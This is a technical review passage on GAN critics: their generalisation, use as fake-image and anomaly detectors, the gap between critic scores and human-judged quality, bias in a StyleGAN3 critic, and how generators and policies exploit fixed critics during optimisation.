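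### A small change to familiar images

A critic can misjudge inputs that are very similar to those it was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues distorted images for the critic's updates but not the generator's, their BigGAN critic was more than 90% accurate on distorted images but less than 10% accurate on the same generator's undistorted ones. Even a mild distortion was enough to ruin training. Random shifts of up to an eighth of the image size (four pixels on CIFAR-10) alone raised the FID from 9.59 to 100.13.

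A critic that was just unfamiliar with undistorted images might have classified about half of them correctly. This one did far worse because the generator had adapted to its errors. The experiment therefore shows how wrong a critic's scores can become when a generator exploits its errors, but not how often a critic would fail on slightly altered images that no generator had tailored to those errors.

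### Judging other generators

Images from another generator are a larger change. To test whether critics can judge them, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, held tournaments between saved critics and saved generators. In each match, a critic classifies a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and the generator gets a win for every image the critic misclassifies. The real images prevent a critic from earning a top rating by classifying everything as generated. A chess rating system then converts the results into a skill rating for each generator.

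The first tournament used 20 snapshots from a single DCGAN run on photographs of house numbers, and the ratings rose as training progressed. In another run, on 70,000 drawings of apples, the ratings kept rising as the generated drawings improved. A Fréchet distance based on features from a house-number classifier stopped improving at step 1,300, before the drawings did.

A larger tournament used 60 critics from three GANs with different losses. They scored images from their own generators, from two class-conditional GANs, which generate images of a requested class, and from an autoregressive model. The resulting ranking agreed with the Fréchet distance except on one of the class-conditional GANs. The two agreed on the autoregressive model even though its typical fault was blur, whereas some of the GANs produced wobbly shapes. Real photographs ranked first, but only narrowly.

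Critics can therefore give useful judgments of generators they never trained against, at least when all the models trained on the same dataset. This is plausible if different generators make some of the same errors. But each rating combines many images and many critics, so it can be right even if critics often score individual images wrongly. Olsson and colleagues offer no theory of when the method should work, and they found a case where it fails. In a toy problem, the generator learned a bell-curve distribution almost perfectly by step 8,000, and critics saved after that point gave no useful judgments. Critics that had trained against ten past versions of their generator could still recognise samples from earlier versions.

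Olsson and colleagues also pointed out that nothing in training pushes an unfamiliar image towards the "generated" side, so a distorted photograph might even rate as "realer than real". They tested this by applying six kinds of distortion to real photographs of house numbers, each at nine strengths:

- Darkening and lightening lowered the ratings more as they became stronger.
- Blur had little effect, perhaps because many of the original photographs are blurry.
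- Noise lowered the ratings drastically at every strength, although strong noise rated slightly better than moderate noise. Early generators often produce similar noise, so the critics had probably learned to reject it.
- Black rectangles lowered the ratings most when they were few and small. Photographs that the rectangles covered completely rated only slightly below lightened ones.

A measure of damage should not rate a completely black image above a photograph with a few small marks, even if it rates both below a real photograph. FID avoided this fault in Heusel and colleagues' tests. The critics' ratings seem to depend on how closely a distortion resembles the faults of the generators they trained against.

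### Critics compared with separate detectors

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Deep Network Generated Images Using Disparities in Color Components*, tested critics as fake detectors. They trained a DCGAN and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on CelebA, and another pair on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a second collection of face photographs. For comparison, they trained separate detectors on the finished generators' images, using 588 statistics of fine detail in the images' colours. The table gives the percentage of images that each critic and detector classified correctly at 128 by 128 pixels.

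| Trained on | Tested on | DCGAN critic | Detector for DCGAN | Wasserstein critic | Detector for Wasserstein GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 98.9 | 100 | 62.8 | 100 |
| CelebA | LFW | 78.6 | 100 | 59.9 | 99.9 |
| LFW | CelebA | 64.8 | 99.7 | 51.4 | 98.3 |

In the second and third rows, the generated images come from a GAN of the same design that trained on the other collection. The DCGAN critic's accuracy fell by between 20 and 34 percentage points when the dataset changed, but the detectors' accuracy barely fell. When the DCGAN critic from LFW classified CelebA images, it rejected 54% of the real photographs and missed only 17% of the generated ones. Like the lookup-table critic, it would have scored well in a test that used only generated images. The 98.9% in the first row may also partly reflect memorisation, since the real test images came from the collection that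 the GAN trained on.

Li and colleagues say the Wasserstein critic did poorly because its generator produces better images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the separate detector classified the same images almost perfectly. The threshold may be part of the problem, since a Wasserstein critic's scores have no fixed zero point.

Critics have also done poorly on deepfake videos, which replace one person's features with another's. In *Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators* (2021), Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues tried several critic designs and then ensembles of critics, but even the ensembles did not perform well on videos from unknown sources.

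#### Errors that many generators share

Separate detectors, like Gulrajani and colleagues' fresh critics, train against finished generators, but they can also train on images from several generators at once. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (Pathak and Dufour, 2023) uses this approach to study what critics leave uncorrected. Pathak and Dufour trained many copies of StyleGAN2 on the same face photographs from different random starting weights, then trained classifiers on the finished generators' images. A classifier trained on images from one copy did not reliably recognise images from the others, but classifiers trained on images from 15 copies caught 99.3% of images from copies they had not trained on.

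This means independently trained generators share many of their errors. Pathak and Dufour call these errors knowledge gaps that critics leave during training. They tried to close the gaps by training new generators to fool both their own critic and a frozen classifier from the first round. They then trained new classifiers on the new generators and repeated the process, giving the generators one more classifier to fool each time.

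| Round | Images caught by first-round classifiers | Images caught by new classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 99.6% | 36.62 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 95.7% | 36.67 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 93.1% | 36.39 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 85.8% | 36.83 |

The generators easily learned to fool the old classifiers, but they replaced the old errors with new ones, which they again largely shared. Image quality hardly changed, so neither set of errors made much difference to FID. Generators that fooled one classifier didn't always fool classifiers with a different design. When generators were trained to fool a ResNet-50 classifier, other ResNet-50 classifiers detected only 5% of their images on average, while Inception-v3 classifiers still detected 51%.

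Pathak and Dufour inferred the gaps from what the separate classifiers detect, without measuring them in the critics. A critic might fail to detect an error, or it might detect the error without giving the generator a gradient that helps correct it. The second possibility is realistic for StyleGAN2, since Karras and colleagues found that its critic's scores for training and generated images can separate completely. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that adversarial training leaves detectable errors in the images, but weaker evidence that the critic cannot detect them.

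### Detectors on newer generators

Separate detectors also depend on their training data. The best-known test of transfer between generators is in Wang and colleagues' 2020 paper *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained a ResNet-50 on images from ProGAN, an earlier GAN, and found that it also recognised images from other GAN designs. But *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021) reports that the detector's accuracy fell from 99.3% on ProGAN images to 75.9% on StyleGAN images. A modified detector trained on the same ProGAN images reached 93.7% on StyleGAN, so the original design accounted for much of the loss.

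The generators of 2025 and 2026 are a harder test, and most of them are not GANs. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches images from 26 of them with real photographs of similar subjects. It tested 15 existing detectors with their published weights and found accuracies from 38.8% to 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The table gives the results for Wang and colleagues' detector in these tests. DailyBench and Treasure-37 are two other recent collections.

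| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | ProGAN | 99.3% |
| ProGAN | StyleGAN | 75.9% |
| ProGAN | AIGI-26 | 52.8% |
| AIGI-26 | AIGI-26, new images from the same generators | 84.8% |
| AIGI-26 | DailyBench | 66.1% |
| AIGI-26 | Treasure-37 | 68.0% |

With its original weights, the detector classified 96.2% of real photographs correctly but only 9.4% of generated images. Several other detectors classified nearly every image as real. Moving the threshold would not have fixed this, because the detectors hardly ranked generated images above real ones. Retraining helped a great deal, which suggests the old training data were a larger problem than the network design. But accuracy fell again on the other two collections, and Ding and colleagues' new detector dropped similarly, from 88.5% to 69.8% and 68.3%.

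These errors were the opposite of those made by Li and colleagues' DCGAN critic, which rejected more than half of the real photographs from an unfamiliar collection. A detector can err in either direction on unfamiliar images, so it needs testing on both real and generated ones.

Other recent benchmarks also found large losses. On *SciFigDetect* (2026), a collection of scientific figures, a detector trained on images from the generator Nano Banana correctly classified 97.57% of that generator's figures but only 28.40% of figures from a GPT model. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images from 42 generators after processing such as compression and blurring. On the hardest processed images, the best conventional detector with its published weights had an AUC of 0.550, where guessing would give 0.5, and the best retrained one reached 0.752. *REALIS* left out older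 GANs, partly because detectors recognised their images almost perfectly.

Some transfer to new generators is possible, however. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested a detector called FOX on 14 generators released after December 2024. Its average AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.888 for the best rival trained on the same data. These figures aren't comparable with the REALIS ones, which are for images chosen and processed to be difficult.

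*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes poor transfer to training images that cover too little of what generators can produce. Its method uses the detector to steer a generator towards realistic images that are hard for the detector to classify, then trains the detector on those images to fill gaps in what it has learned. The arrangement resembles a GAN, but its purpose is to improve the detector. The method outperformed a recent leading one by an average of 4.6% across seven benchmarks.

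### Critics as anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector flags abnormal inputs, such as a cyclist in a pedestrian area. Abnormal examples are rare, so the detector is usually trained on normal data alone. A GAN critic seems well suited to this because it returns a score for any input and needs only normal data, since the generator supplies the examples for the other class.

The critic can detect anomalies for part of the training run. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that early generators produce nearly random samples, which serve as mild anomalies. As the generator improves, its samples move closer to the normal data, and the critic's boundary around that data tightens. If training continues until the generator matches the normal data, the critic's output approaches ½ everywhere, and the critic can no longer detect anomalies.

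Stopping before that point still leaves a more basic problem, because the density ratio doesn't measure how normal an input is. Suppose normal data follow a bell curve centred at 1 and generated samples follow one centred at 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal score is then $x-0.5$. An input of 10 scores 9.5, which means odds of about 13,000 to 1 that it is real rather than generated. Yet it is an extreme anomaly, nine standard deviations from the centre of the normal data. The score correctly reflects that the input is more probable under the real distribution than under the generated one, but the input is extremely improbable under both.

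#### Generating samples at the edge

Changing which samples the generator produces can make the critic's score useful for detecting anomalies. *Fence GAN* (Ngo, Winarto and colleagues, 2019) trains the generator to produce samples at the boundary of the normal data instead of inside it. According to *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), one term in the generator's loss pushes the critic's output on these samples toward a chosen value between 0 and 1, and a second spreads the samples around the whole boundary. The critic then trains on negative examples on every side of the normal data. In the bell-curve example, some of them would lie to the right of the normal data, so the critic's score could no longer rise indefinitely in that direction.

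Ngo and colleagues report that their method classified anomalies better than the leading methods of the time on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the network traffic dataset KDD99. However, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* warns that GAN training is unstable, so the generated samples can vary in quality, which can make the detector unreliable.

#### Old is Gold

*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) measured this instability. Its generator receives a normal image with added noise, instead of random numbers, and learns to reconstruct the original, while the critic learns to tell originals from reconstructions. At test time, the generator reconstructs each new image, and the critic's output for the reconstruction is the anomaly score. This should work because the generator has learned to reconstruct only normal images and should do worse on abnormal ones.

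The method was tested on UCSD Ped2, a set of surveillance videos in which most frames show only pedestrians and the anomalies include bicycles, skateboards and vehicles. How well it detected anomalies sometimes changed substantially from one pass through the training data to the next. Without labelled anomalies, a user would have no reliable way to choose when to stop training.

Zaheer and colleagues therefore added a second phase, which changes the critic's task from separating real and generated images to separating good and bad reconstructions:

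1. During ordinary training, they save a copy of the generator after the first pass through the data, when its reconstructions are still poor.
2. After 20 to 30 passes, they stop updating the generator and continue training only the critic, for 75 steps.
3. The good examples are real images and the current generator's reconstructions of them.
4. Some of the bad examples are the old generator's reconstructions. Others imitate anomalies. To make these, the program averages two of the old generator's reconstructions pixel by pixel and passes the result through the current generator.

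The second phase raised the AUC on UCSD Ped2 from 0.929 to 0.981, slightly above the 0.978 of the best earlier method in the comparison. The larger benefit was stability, since results were consistently good whichever pass the second phase started from, and further training did not make them worse.

They also trained on photographs of one, three or five kinds of object from Caltech-256 and tested whether the method could detect unrelated images:

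| Kinds of normal object | AUC, earlier critic-based method | AUC, Old is Gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.942 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.977 |
| 5 | 0.923 | 0.981 |

Both kinds of bad example contributed to the result on UCSD Ped2. The AUC was 0.951 without the imitation anomalies and 0.959 without the old generator's reconstructions. When Zaheer and colleagues kept both but skipped the last step for the imitation anomalies, giving the critic the averaged images directly, the AUC fell to 0.885, worse than with no second phase. At test time the critic receives only images that have passed through the current generator. The averaged images had not, so the critic probably learned from them to detect differences that it would never encounter in use.

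## Whether a high score means high quality

Ordinary GAN training labels images only as real or generated, but people use critics to rate images, to pick out good generated samples or find bad photographs in a dataset.

### Quality, density ratio, typicality and membership

Quality here means a human judgement about a single sample, such as a viewer's rating of an image or a choice between two images. A critic's score might instead reflect one of three other properties:

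- the density ratio, which compares how common such images are among real and generated samples
- typicality, which means that the image's probability under the real distribution is about what one would expect of a real sample
- membership of the training set

Each pair of properties can come apart, as these examples show.

| Input | High or present | Low or absent |
|---|---|---|
| A blurry photograph, if the generator makes too few blurry images | Density ratio | Quality |
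| A superb photograph of a very unusual scene | Quality | Typicality |
| A badly cropped photograph from the training set | Membership | Quality |
| A rare image in the three-kinds example | Density ratio | Typicality |
| A new photograph of that rare kind | Density ratio | Membership |
| A new photograph of an ordinary scene | Typicality | Membership |

An image's probability under the real distribution may seem the most natural substitute for its quality. In *GIQA*, Gu, Bao and colleagues (2020) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of real images and scored each generated image by its density under that mixture. They report that the scores were consistent with human judgements, although they tested only pairs of images on which observers agreed.

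*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) uses coin tosses to show that probability can fail badly in other cases. Suppose a program simulates 100 tosses of a coin with a 51% chance of heads. The most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads, but anyone who received it would suspect a bug.

Checking whether a sample's probability is typical, rather than high, doesn't solve this. All sequences of ten fair coin tosses are equally probable, so ten tails in a row is exactly as typical as a mixed sequence. Theis argues that both measures wrongly assume the sample came from the real distribution, when the question is whether it did. A density ratio compares two possible origins, but the result depends on which generator is the alternative.

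### Ranking a dataset with a critic

In *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, Gwern describes using trained BigGAN and StyleGAN critics to clean datasets of anime faces. An automatic detector had cropped the faces from larger illustrations, and Gwern estimates that about 90% of the crops were excellent, 5% were poor and 5% weren't faces but things like elbows and armpits.

One way to clean a GAN's training data is to score every real image with the critic, review the lowest- and highest-scoring images, delete the bad ones and train the GAN on the rest. Scoring takes only an hour or two, even for a large dataset. The lowest-scoring images were often badly cropped or low-quality faces, and deleting the worst of them improved the GANs. But the highest-scoring images also included many anomalies that needed deleting.

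Gwern's explanation is that a tiny share of the crops in the dataset mistakenly show a whole figure, and a generator of faces can't learn to draw whole bodies because the critic would easily detect its clumsy first attempts. So an image of a whole figure is almost certainly real, and it scores high for the same reason as the rare images in the three-kinds example.

The density ratio could also explain the bad crops at the bottom of the ranking. If the generator often produces garbled faces, a garbled real image resembles its output and scores low, like the blurry images in the example. A faulty crop would then rank at the bottom if the generator makes similar images and at the top if it doesn't.

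Gwern also suspects memorisation, and suggests that a critic from the end of a run without augmentation may be a poor choice for ranking. Scoring crops kept out of training could help separate the two explanations. Whole figures among them should still score high if the cause is that the generator can't make them, but not if the critic has memorised individual images.

Gwern later learned that the first ranking code was faulty, so some of the anomalies at the top of that ranking may have come from the code. According to a second-hand report, a corrected version worked much better, but its rankings still didn't really match realism.

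### Scores that depend on the rest of the batch

Even with a good critic, ranking images by score can go wrong because an image's score may depend on the other images in its batch. StyleGAN2's critic has a layer that calculates how much the features of images in the same batch vary, and it uses the result as an extra feature. This helps it detect a generator that keeps making nearly the same image, but the same portrait could score differently among near-duplicates than among varied faces.

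*Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN* includes a script by Shao Xuning that deals with this. It shuffles the images and scores them in batches of four, does so five times, and averages each image's five scores. Each image is therefore scored alongside up to 15 others.

Averaging makes the ranking depend less on which images happen to be grouped together. The scores still depend on the whole collection, though, so averages from a varied dataset and a uniform one are not directly comparable. Scoring each image alone would not help, because a single image has no variation, and during training the critic would receive a batch with almost no variation only if the generator had collapsed to a single image.

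A critic that takes several images at once also differs from a human viewer. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) points out that matching a distribution is a property of a set of outputs, whereas people judge realism one image at a time. It considers critics that score a single output and critics that score a batch.

### Colour, skin tone and hair in a StyleGAN3 critic

A critic's score can also depend on attributes unrelated to quality. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested the critic of a StyleGAN3 model that its developers had trained on FFHQ.

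They first scored every photograph in FFHQ and examined the 100 highest and 100 lowest. Human raters labelled the perceived race of people in samples from both groups. Of the people labelled in the top group, 74% were White and none were Black. Black was the most common label in the bottom group. Scores rose steadily with brightness, and redder images scored higher. Many of the top images showed people with pink hair, which is uncommon in the dataset.

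In a second study, they collected 1,043 new faces through Google Image Search. Online participants labelled each face as Asian, Black or white and rated its skin tone, hair length and other attributes. The researchers removed faces on which fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed about race. Their main findings were:

- White men with short hair scored highest.
- Long hair lowered men's scores, least for Asian men. Black men with long hair scored lowest of all.
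- Hair length made no substantial difference for Asian and white women, but long hair lowered the scores of Black women.
- In a regression on the ratings, long hair and dark skin lowered scores the most.

Brightness and skin tone explained only part of the differences between racial groups.

Grissom and colleagues call the preference for uncommon colours pathological because the frequency of those colours in the training data can't explain it. But the density ratio also depends on how often the generator produces them. If pink hair is uncommon in FFHQ and even less common in the generator's output, it should score high. The ratio might also explain a result that surprised them. White men with short hair outscored white women, although earlier research had found that the most common generated face was a white woman's. A critic should give lower scores to faces that its generator makes too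 often.

The density ratio is a less plausible explanation for the critic's low scores for Black men with long hair, since the generator would have to produce such faces more often than they occur in FFHQ. The faces in the second study also came from outside the critic's training distribution, where its scores can be arbitrary. Measuring how often the generator produces each attribute would show how much of the bias the ratio explains.

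StyleGAN3 uses the same critic design as StyleGAN2, and Grissom and colleagues do not describe how they batched the images. If they scored similar faces together, the batching could have affected the differences between groups.

Whatever its cause, the bias matters when people use a critic to clean data. Deleting the lowest-scoring photographs from FFHQ would disproportionately remove Black people's faces, even if those photographs were excellent.

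### Comparisons with human ratings

The least demanding test is to look at the extremes of the ranking. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) scored 20,000 generated celebrity faces with a fine-tuned critic from ProGAN and presents the highest- and lowest-scoring images as the most and least realistic. This suggests that a critic can find its own generator's worst failures, but it is little evidence of how well the critic orders the images in between. There were also no independent ratings of the images.

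#### Music

The most direct comparison with human ratings is in *Perceiving Music Quality with GANs* (Hilmkil, Thomé and Arpteg, 2020). The researchers trained a GAN with the hinge loss on professionally produced music tracks from 13 genres. They then took 195 four-second clips from other tracks and made four damaged versions of each, using distortion, a low-pass filter, a limiter or added noise. At least five people rated the audio quality of each of the 975 clips on a scale from 1 to 5.

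The researchers compared the critic's scores with the median ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The overall correlation was 0.426, so the critic's ranking accounts for about 18% of the variation in the listeners' ranking. By genre, it ranged from 0.221 for electronica and dance to 0.677 for funk.

| Type of damage | Correlation between score and rating |
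|---|---|
| Noise | 0.359 |
| Distortion | 0.349 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.222 |
| Limiter | 0.120 (not statistically significant) |

All four correlations are lower than the overall one, so part of the overall agreement must come from differences between types of clip, such as between noisy clips and undamaged ones. The critic was worse at ranking clips with the same kind of damage.

Some of the low figures have other explanations. Listeners barely reacted to the limiter, so there was little reaction for the scores to match. The critic's input contained no frequencies above 8 kHz, so it could not detect a filter that removed only frequencies above that limit.

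The critic did better than spectral flatness, a simple measure of how noise-like a sound is, when both used the same reduced recordings (0.426 against 0.345, ignoring the sign). A comparison with the undamaged original did better still, at 0.510. The critic's result is good evidence that its scores contain some information about quality, even for kinds of damage absent from training. However, the relationship is too weak for judging individual clips, and none of the clips came from a generator.

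#### How well people agree with each other

Human judgements also vary, which limits how closely any score can match them. In *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019), Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues trained a model directly on people's ratings of realism. It predicted the ratings with 66% accuracy, the same rate at which the raters agreed with one another.

Agreement can be low even among experts. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked two dermatologists to tell generated pictures of melanomas from real ones. The dermatologists were right 66.5% of the time, and their agreement with each other was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they were judging whether the images were real, not rating their quality.

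#### Critics for recent image generators

Recent work makes critics more useful for judging quality by changing the images used as real examples. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to distinguish 500 chosen high-quality images from the ordinary output of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. The chosen images come from JourneyDB, a collection of images that are also AI-generated. Because the positive examples are all good images, recognising quality helps the critic tell the two sets apart.

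Researchers generated ten images for each prompt and ranked them by the critic's score. Higher-ranked images also scored better on PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, three models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Choosing the critic's top-ranked image raised the average ImageReward score from −0.040 to 0.072 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.790 to 0.890 for the newer SDXL.

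The critic measures how closely an image resembles those chosen as positive examples, which need not mean quality. When Liu and colleagues used safe images as the positive examples, choosing images by score reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's measure of inappropriate content from 42 to 34. But the images also matched their prompts less well, with CLIPScore falling from 0.698 to 0.659.

Preference models are also an imperfect substitute for people. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, found that these models often give low scores to high-quality reference images, and that some give higher scores to oversaturated colours. Both groups also asked people to compare images, but they did so to test whether tuning their generators with critic scores had helped. Those comparisons don't show how closely the score of a single image matches a person's rating.

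### Why scores from two critics share no scale

Suppose two GANs train on the same photographs, and both have optimal logistic critics. For any image $x$, the difference between the two scores is

$$s_1(x)-s_2(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{q_1(x)}-\log\frac{p(x)}{q_2(x)}=\log\frac{q_2(x)}{q_1(x)}.$$

Subtracting one critic's score from the other's cancels out the real distribution. If an image scores 3 with the first critic and 1 with the second, it is about 7.4 times as common in the second generator's output as in the first's. The difference contains no information about the image's quality or how common it is among real photographs.

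The scores of actual critics also depend on the loss, the regularisation and the length of training, so we can't compare two generators by scoring each one's images with its own critic. Converting the scores to ranks on a shared set of images would remove differences in scale, but the two critics could still rank the images differently.

In principle, a fixed alternative to the real distribution would remove the dependence on the generator. Theis proposes a "universal critic",

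$$U(x)=-\log P(x)-K(x),$$

where $P$ is the real distribution and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. Low values mean realistic. A long run of heads from a fair coin has a high value, because it is improbable but a very short program can produce it. A random-looking sequence is just as improbable, but it needs a long program, so its value is close to zero. The measure is equivalent to a density ratio in which a fixed mixture of all computable distributions replaces the generator. But no program can calculate $K$ exactly, so Theis offers the universal critic as a guide for designing practical measures.

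Recent methods avoid the problem by using only relative scores. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic's scores to train fast image generators, although the researchers found these scores unstable and poorly calibrated early in training. For each prompt, they generate a group of images, subtract the group's average score from each image's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. Mao and colleagues do the same. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 10, 30 and 50 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This makes the critic's scale irrelevant, but it also discards any information about the group as a whole, so the best of several bad images can get the same normalized score as the best of several good ones.

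## What happens when a system is optimised against the score

Filtering selects among images that a generator already produces, which limits the damage a critic's mistakes can do. Training a system to raise the critic's score removes this limit, because the system can learn to produce outputs unlike any the critic was trained on.

Suppose a score is the sum of an output's true quality and an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 random outputs, the highest score averages about 4.6, half of which is error. Choosing the highest score favours outputs with large positive errors, even though the errors average about zero over all 1,000. Quality still rises in this example because the typical error is the same size for all outputs. Quality can fall when optimisation reaches outputs far from the training data, where errors may be much larger than any difference in quality.

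The earlier critic $s_A(x)=10x-5$, which separates real samples at 1 from generated samples at 0, shows how retraining helps. A generator that follows the slope of the score moves towards 1, passes it, and at 3 gets a score of 25. If the critic stays fixed, the generator can keep moving in that direction indefinitely. Retraining labels the samples at 3 as generated, so the critic must score them below the real samples at 1. A straight-line critic can do this only by reversing its slope, which sends the generator back.

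Retraining turns the inputs the critic scores wrongly into its next training examples. In a GAN this requires no human labelling, since every generated sample is labelled 0. But the critic has to correct its errors faster than the generator finds new ones.

### Freezing one network at a time

Brock and colleagues froze one of BigGAN's two networks before the run collapsed and continued to train the other. When they froze the generator, the critic remained stable, and its losses on real and generated images both fell slowly towards zero. When they froze the critic, the generator collapsed immediately and drove the critic's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3.

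A frozen critic's scores for real images can't change, so the increase must have come from generated images. Under the hinge loss, a loss of 300 on generated images means an average score of about 299, while a real photograph needs to score only 1 for its loss to be zero. The generator produced these high-scoring images while its output was breaking down. This is strong evidence that a critic's score stops indicating realism when a generator optimises against it alone. It is weaker evidence about how quickly this would happen with other critics, since BigGAN's critic had memorised its training set and the run was already close to collapse.

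Changing the step sizes had similar effects. Reducing only the critic's step size caused immediate collapse, which Brock and colleagues attribute to the critic no longer keeping up with the generator. Reducing only the generator's step size delayed collapse, sometimes by more than 100,000 steps, but the generator stopped improving. Extra critic updates either made no difference or delayed collapse, and when they delayed it, the generator again stopped improving. A critic that keeps up therefore seems necessary for stable training but not sufficient.

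Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, found the same weakness in a critic that predicts correctness instead of realness. Their language model writes an answer by gradually removing noise from a numerical representation of the whole text. A program can check the finished answer but supplies no gradient, so they trained a critic to predict the result of that check from an unfinished answer. They tested it on Game24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The model solved 44.0% of the puzzles before it was trained with the critic.

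| Critic during training | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained after each model update | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Fixed | 49.3% | 0.5% |

Both runs started with the same critic, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual outcomes on the original model's answers. Despite this accuracy, the fixed critic ended up predicting almost certain success for answers that were nearly all wrong.

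### Critics as rewards in imitation learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, to choose actions that earn high numerical rewards. Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert instead of a stated reward. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) trains a critic to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's and uses the critic's output as the reward.

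Let $p$ be the distribution of the expert's situations and actions, and $q$ the policy's. Papers use different functions of the critic's output as the reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is the logit. For an optimal critic this is the log density ratio, so the policy's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

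The average score is zero if the policy behaves exactly like the expert and negative otherwise. This holds only when the critic is optimal for the current policy. If the critic stays fixed after training against an earlier policy $q_0$, a new policy's average score is the average of $\log(p/q_0)$, which is highest when the policy always chooses whatever has the largest ratio $p/q_0$.

In the example with three kinds of image, a generator would score an average of 0.08 by matching the real distribution and 4.61 by producing only rare images. So maximising a fixed critic's score without limit gives the wrong result even if the critic has no errors. A critic retrained on the new generator would give rare images −4.61, because they would now be a hundred times too common.

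A penalty for moving away from $q_0$ solves this without retraining, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p}{q_0}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0) = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The best policy is then the expert's, provided the ratio is accurate and the penalty's weight is exactly 1. A weight of 0.1 would raise the ratio to the tenth power, as a $\beta$ of 0.1 does in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*.

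*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective of this form for robots that must learn from recordings alone. Its $p$ is the distribution of high-performing demonstrations, and $q_0$ is a large pool of unlabelled recordings. Both datasets are fixed, so the ratio doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. The method also uses another critic to identify behaviour that appears in a separate set of safe demonstrations, and restricts the policy to that behaviour. Fixed critics are less risky here because the objective keeps the policy near the data they were trained on.

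#### When the reward is reusable

If GAIL succeeds completely, $q$ equals $p$ and the optimal reward is the same everywhere, so a saved critic can't be used to train a new policy. If training stops earlier, the critic only compares the expert with the last policy. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore states that GAIL "does not recover reward functions at all".

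Finn and colleagues suggested a way around this in 2016. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes their critic, which has the score

$$r(x,a)-\log\pi(a\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $\pi(a\mid x)$ the policy's probability of choosing it. Unlike a GAN generator's density, a policy's probability for an action is usually available, so the network only has to learn $r$. Once the policy reaches the same situations as the expert, equally often, the optimal $r$ is the logarithm of the expert's own probability of choosing the action. It no longer depends on the policy, just as the known noise density drops out in noise-contrastive estimation.

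The policy then maximises the average of $r-\log\pi$. The second term rewards variety, which prevents the policy from always choosing the action with the highest $r$. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that the $\pi$ in this objective is the policy currently being optimised, not the one the critic trained against. The objective therefore does not match any known adversarial one, and the paper derives it without a GAN.

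A reward learned this way can still depend on the old surroundings. If the expert always turns left because a wall blocks the way right, $r$ rewards turning left even after someone removes the wall. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of the 2017 paper, splits the learned function into

$$g(x,a)+\gamma h(x')-h(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Over a whole sequence of steps, the $h$ terms cancel except at the two ends. They can thus account for the route the expert took without changing which policy is best, leaving $g$ to represent the goal.

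AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant if both that reward and $g$ depend only on the situation, and each action has a predictable result. The 2017 paper confirmed this in small problems and found that the learned rewards still worked after the environment changed. Reusing a learned reward is still risky, because a new policy may reach situations that neither the expert nor any earlier policy visited, where no training data constrained $g$.

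#### Choosing a diffusion model's settings

In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) avoid reusing an old critic by retraining it at every iteration, along with a small policy that controls how a diffusion model generates images. The diffusion model itself stays unchanged. At each step the policy can, for example, add noise or change how strongly the requested class guides the image. The critic compares the partly finished images with real images at the same noise level.

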